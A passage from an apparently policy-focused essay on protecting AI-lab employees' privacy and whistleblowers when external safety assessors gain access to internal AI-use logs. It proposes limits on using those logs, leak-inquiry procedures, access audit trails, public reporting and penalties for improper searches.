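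OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on security, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, but none headed staff privacy. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one six-week pilot in detail but contains no rule on staff records. OpenAI vets the assessors for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and may ask them to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. These redactions could cover employees' personal details, but OpenAI decides whether to request them. An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will mostly study transcripts from training and testing, which probably contain much less about employees than transcripts of internal use do.

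The public terms of both arrangements therefore appear not to address staff privacy, though they are clearer about what happens when an employee wants to talk. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

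An employee who noticed an executive's secret training run could hardly use this route without the company finding out. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would help whistleblowers much more, provided the company didn't search its logs to find out who attended.

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement want assessors to see more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Access would help them find problems nobody had thought to show them, but it would also let outsiders read thousands of private exchanges between people who never agreed to that. A reasonable starting point is Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that assessors receive whatever they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing.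 Staff privacy would often be a good reason, though the company would sometimes use it as an excuse.

Developers could reduce this conflict by showing assessors coded sessions first and handling any request for a name as they would one from an internal reviewer. The contract should also bar assessors from telling managers about anything outside the agreed subject, and bar the company from asking assessors who they spoke to.

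### Bars on other uses

A developer could state the main bars in a few sentences:

> Nobody may use the log, or anything learned from it, to decide a person's pay, promotion, assignments, access to computing power or dismissal, unless an inquiry finds that the person committed an act on the published list. Nobody may use it to identify people who report wrongdoing or organise with colleagues. Nobody may use it to look for the source of a leak except under the leak procedure.

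The first sentence covers promotions and layoffs as well as formal reviews, and it must also cover summaries and rankings derived from the log.

Some leaks are serious thefts, so there should be a procedure for investigating them. An inquiry should start with a specific loss, such as a copied model, and first check the records of who opened the file. An investigator could ask to search the usage log only if those records were inadequate, and only for a named document over a period of days. The people who approve unmasking would also have to approve the search. They should refuse if the leaked material concerns a safety problem or possible wrongdoing, and a report to a regulator should never count as a leak.

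The line between leaking and legitimate cooperation is already disputed. OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during a collaboration with outside researchers, according to thezvi, who warns that this could discourage others from speaking to assessors. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. No public evidence shows that OpenAI relied on AI-use logs in these cases. But a leak procedure that let only the company decide what counted as inappropriate sharing would give staff little protection.

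### What makes a bar hold

A chief executive can change an ordinary policy with an email, but a term in each employment contract, or an agreement with a works council or union, is harder to remove because the other side has to agree. The term or agreement should keep records under the rules that applied when the company made them. Otherwise the company could collect two years of prompts under a strict rule and then relax the rule for those prompts.

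The company can also promise not to use improperly obtained records in disciplinary hearings or in court. This removes one reason to open logs improperly, but a manager could still read an employee's prompts, learn that she plans to complain and then find another reason to dismiss her. The promise should therefore also cover any evidence found through those records. If someone improperly opened an employee's sessions in the year before her dismissal, the company should have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

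Staff can't make much use of these rights if they don't know that someone has read their prompts. The system should record every search and let staff see when someone opened their sessions, in what role and for what reason. It has to count filters, exports and questions put to an AI model as searches, to close the loophole that kept some searches of Americans' messages out of the FBI's audits. During an inquiry, the company could wait up to 90 days to show staff the entry where the law allows, and longer only if the board committee agrees. This delay would keep an executive who was plotting something from using the record as an early warning.

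Recording who opens the logs should also deter snooping. In the hospital trial, staff almost stopped snooping once they received an email saying that the system had detected it. Whenever someone opened a session, the system could immediately notify that person and the elected gatekeeper that the access had been recorded.

Each year the company could publish how many flags reviewers examined, how many names they requested, how often the holders refused and how many cases led to action, so that people outside an inquiry can judge the scheme as a whole. If the holders approved all 24 requests in a year, they were probably not reading them closely. The report should give separate figures for senior staff, since a company that identifies two dozen researchers and no executives over several years may be avoiding scrutiny of its leaders. Each group must be large enough that readers can't work out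 who was involved.

Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. If a developer included its log rules in that framework, the auditor might also be able to check the counts.

Penalties have to apply to both the person who improperly searches the logs and the person who asked for the search. A security analyst who searches for a whistleblower on a director's orders has more to fear from refusing than from obeying, unless the contract protects analysts who refuse and makes the search a ground for dismissing the director. The employee whose logs were searched would find it hard to prove how much harm the search did, so a contract could set a fixed payment for each improper search. Six months' salary, for example, would be far more than the 200 euros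 that a German court awarded for misuse of personnel data. A large developer could still afford that, so executives should also lose part of their bonus or shares, and the board committee rather than the chief executive should decide when this happens.
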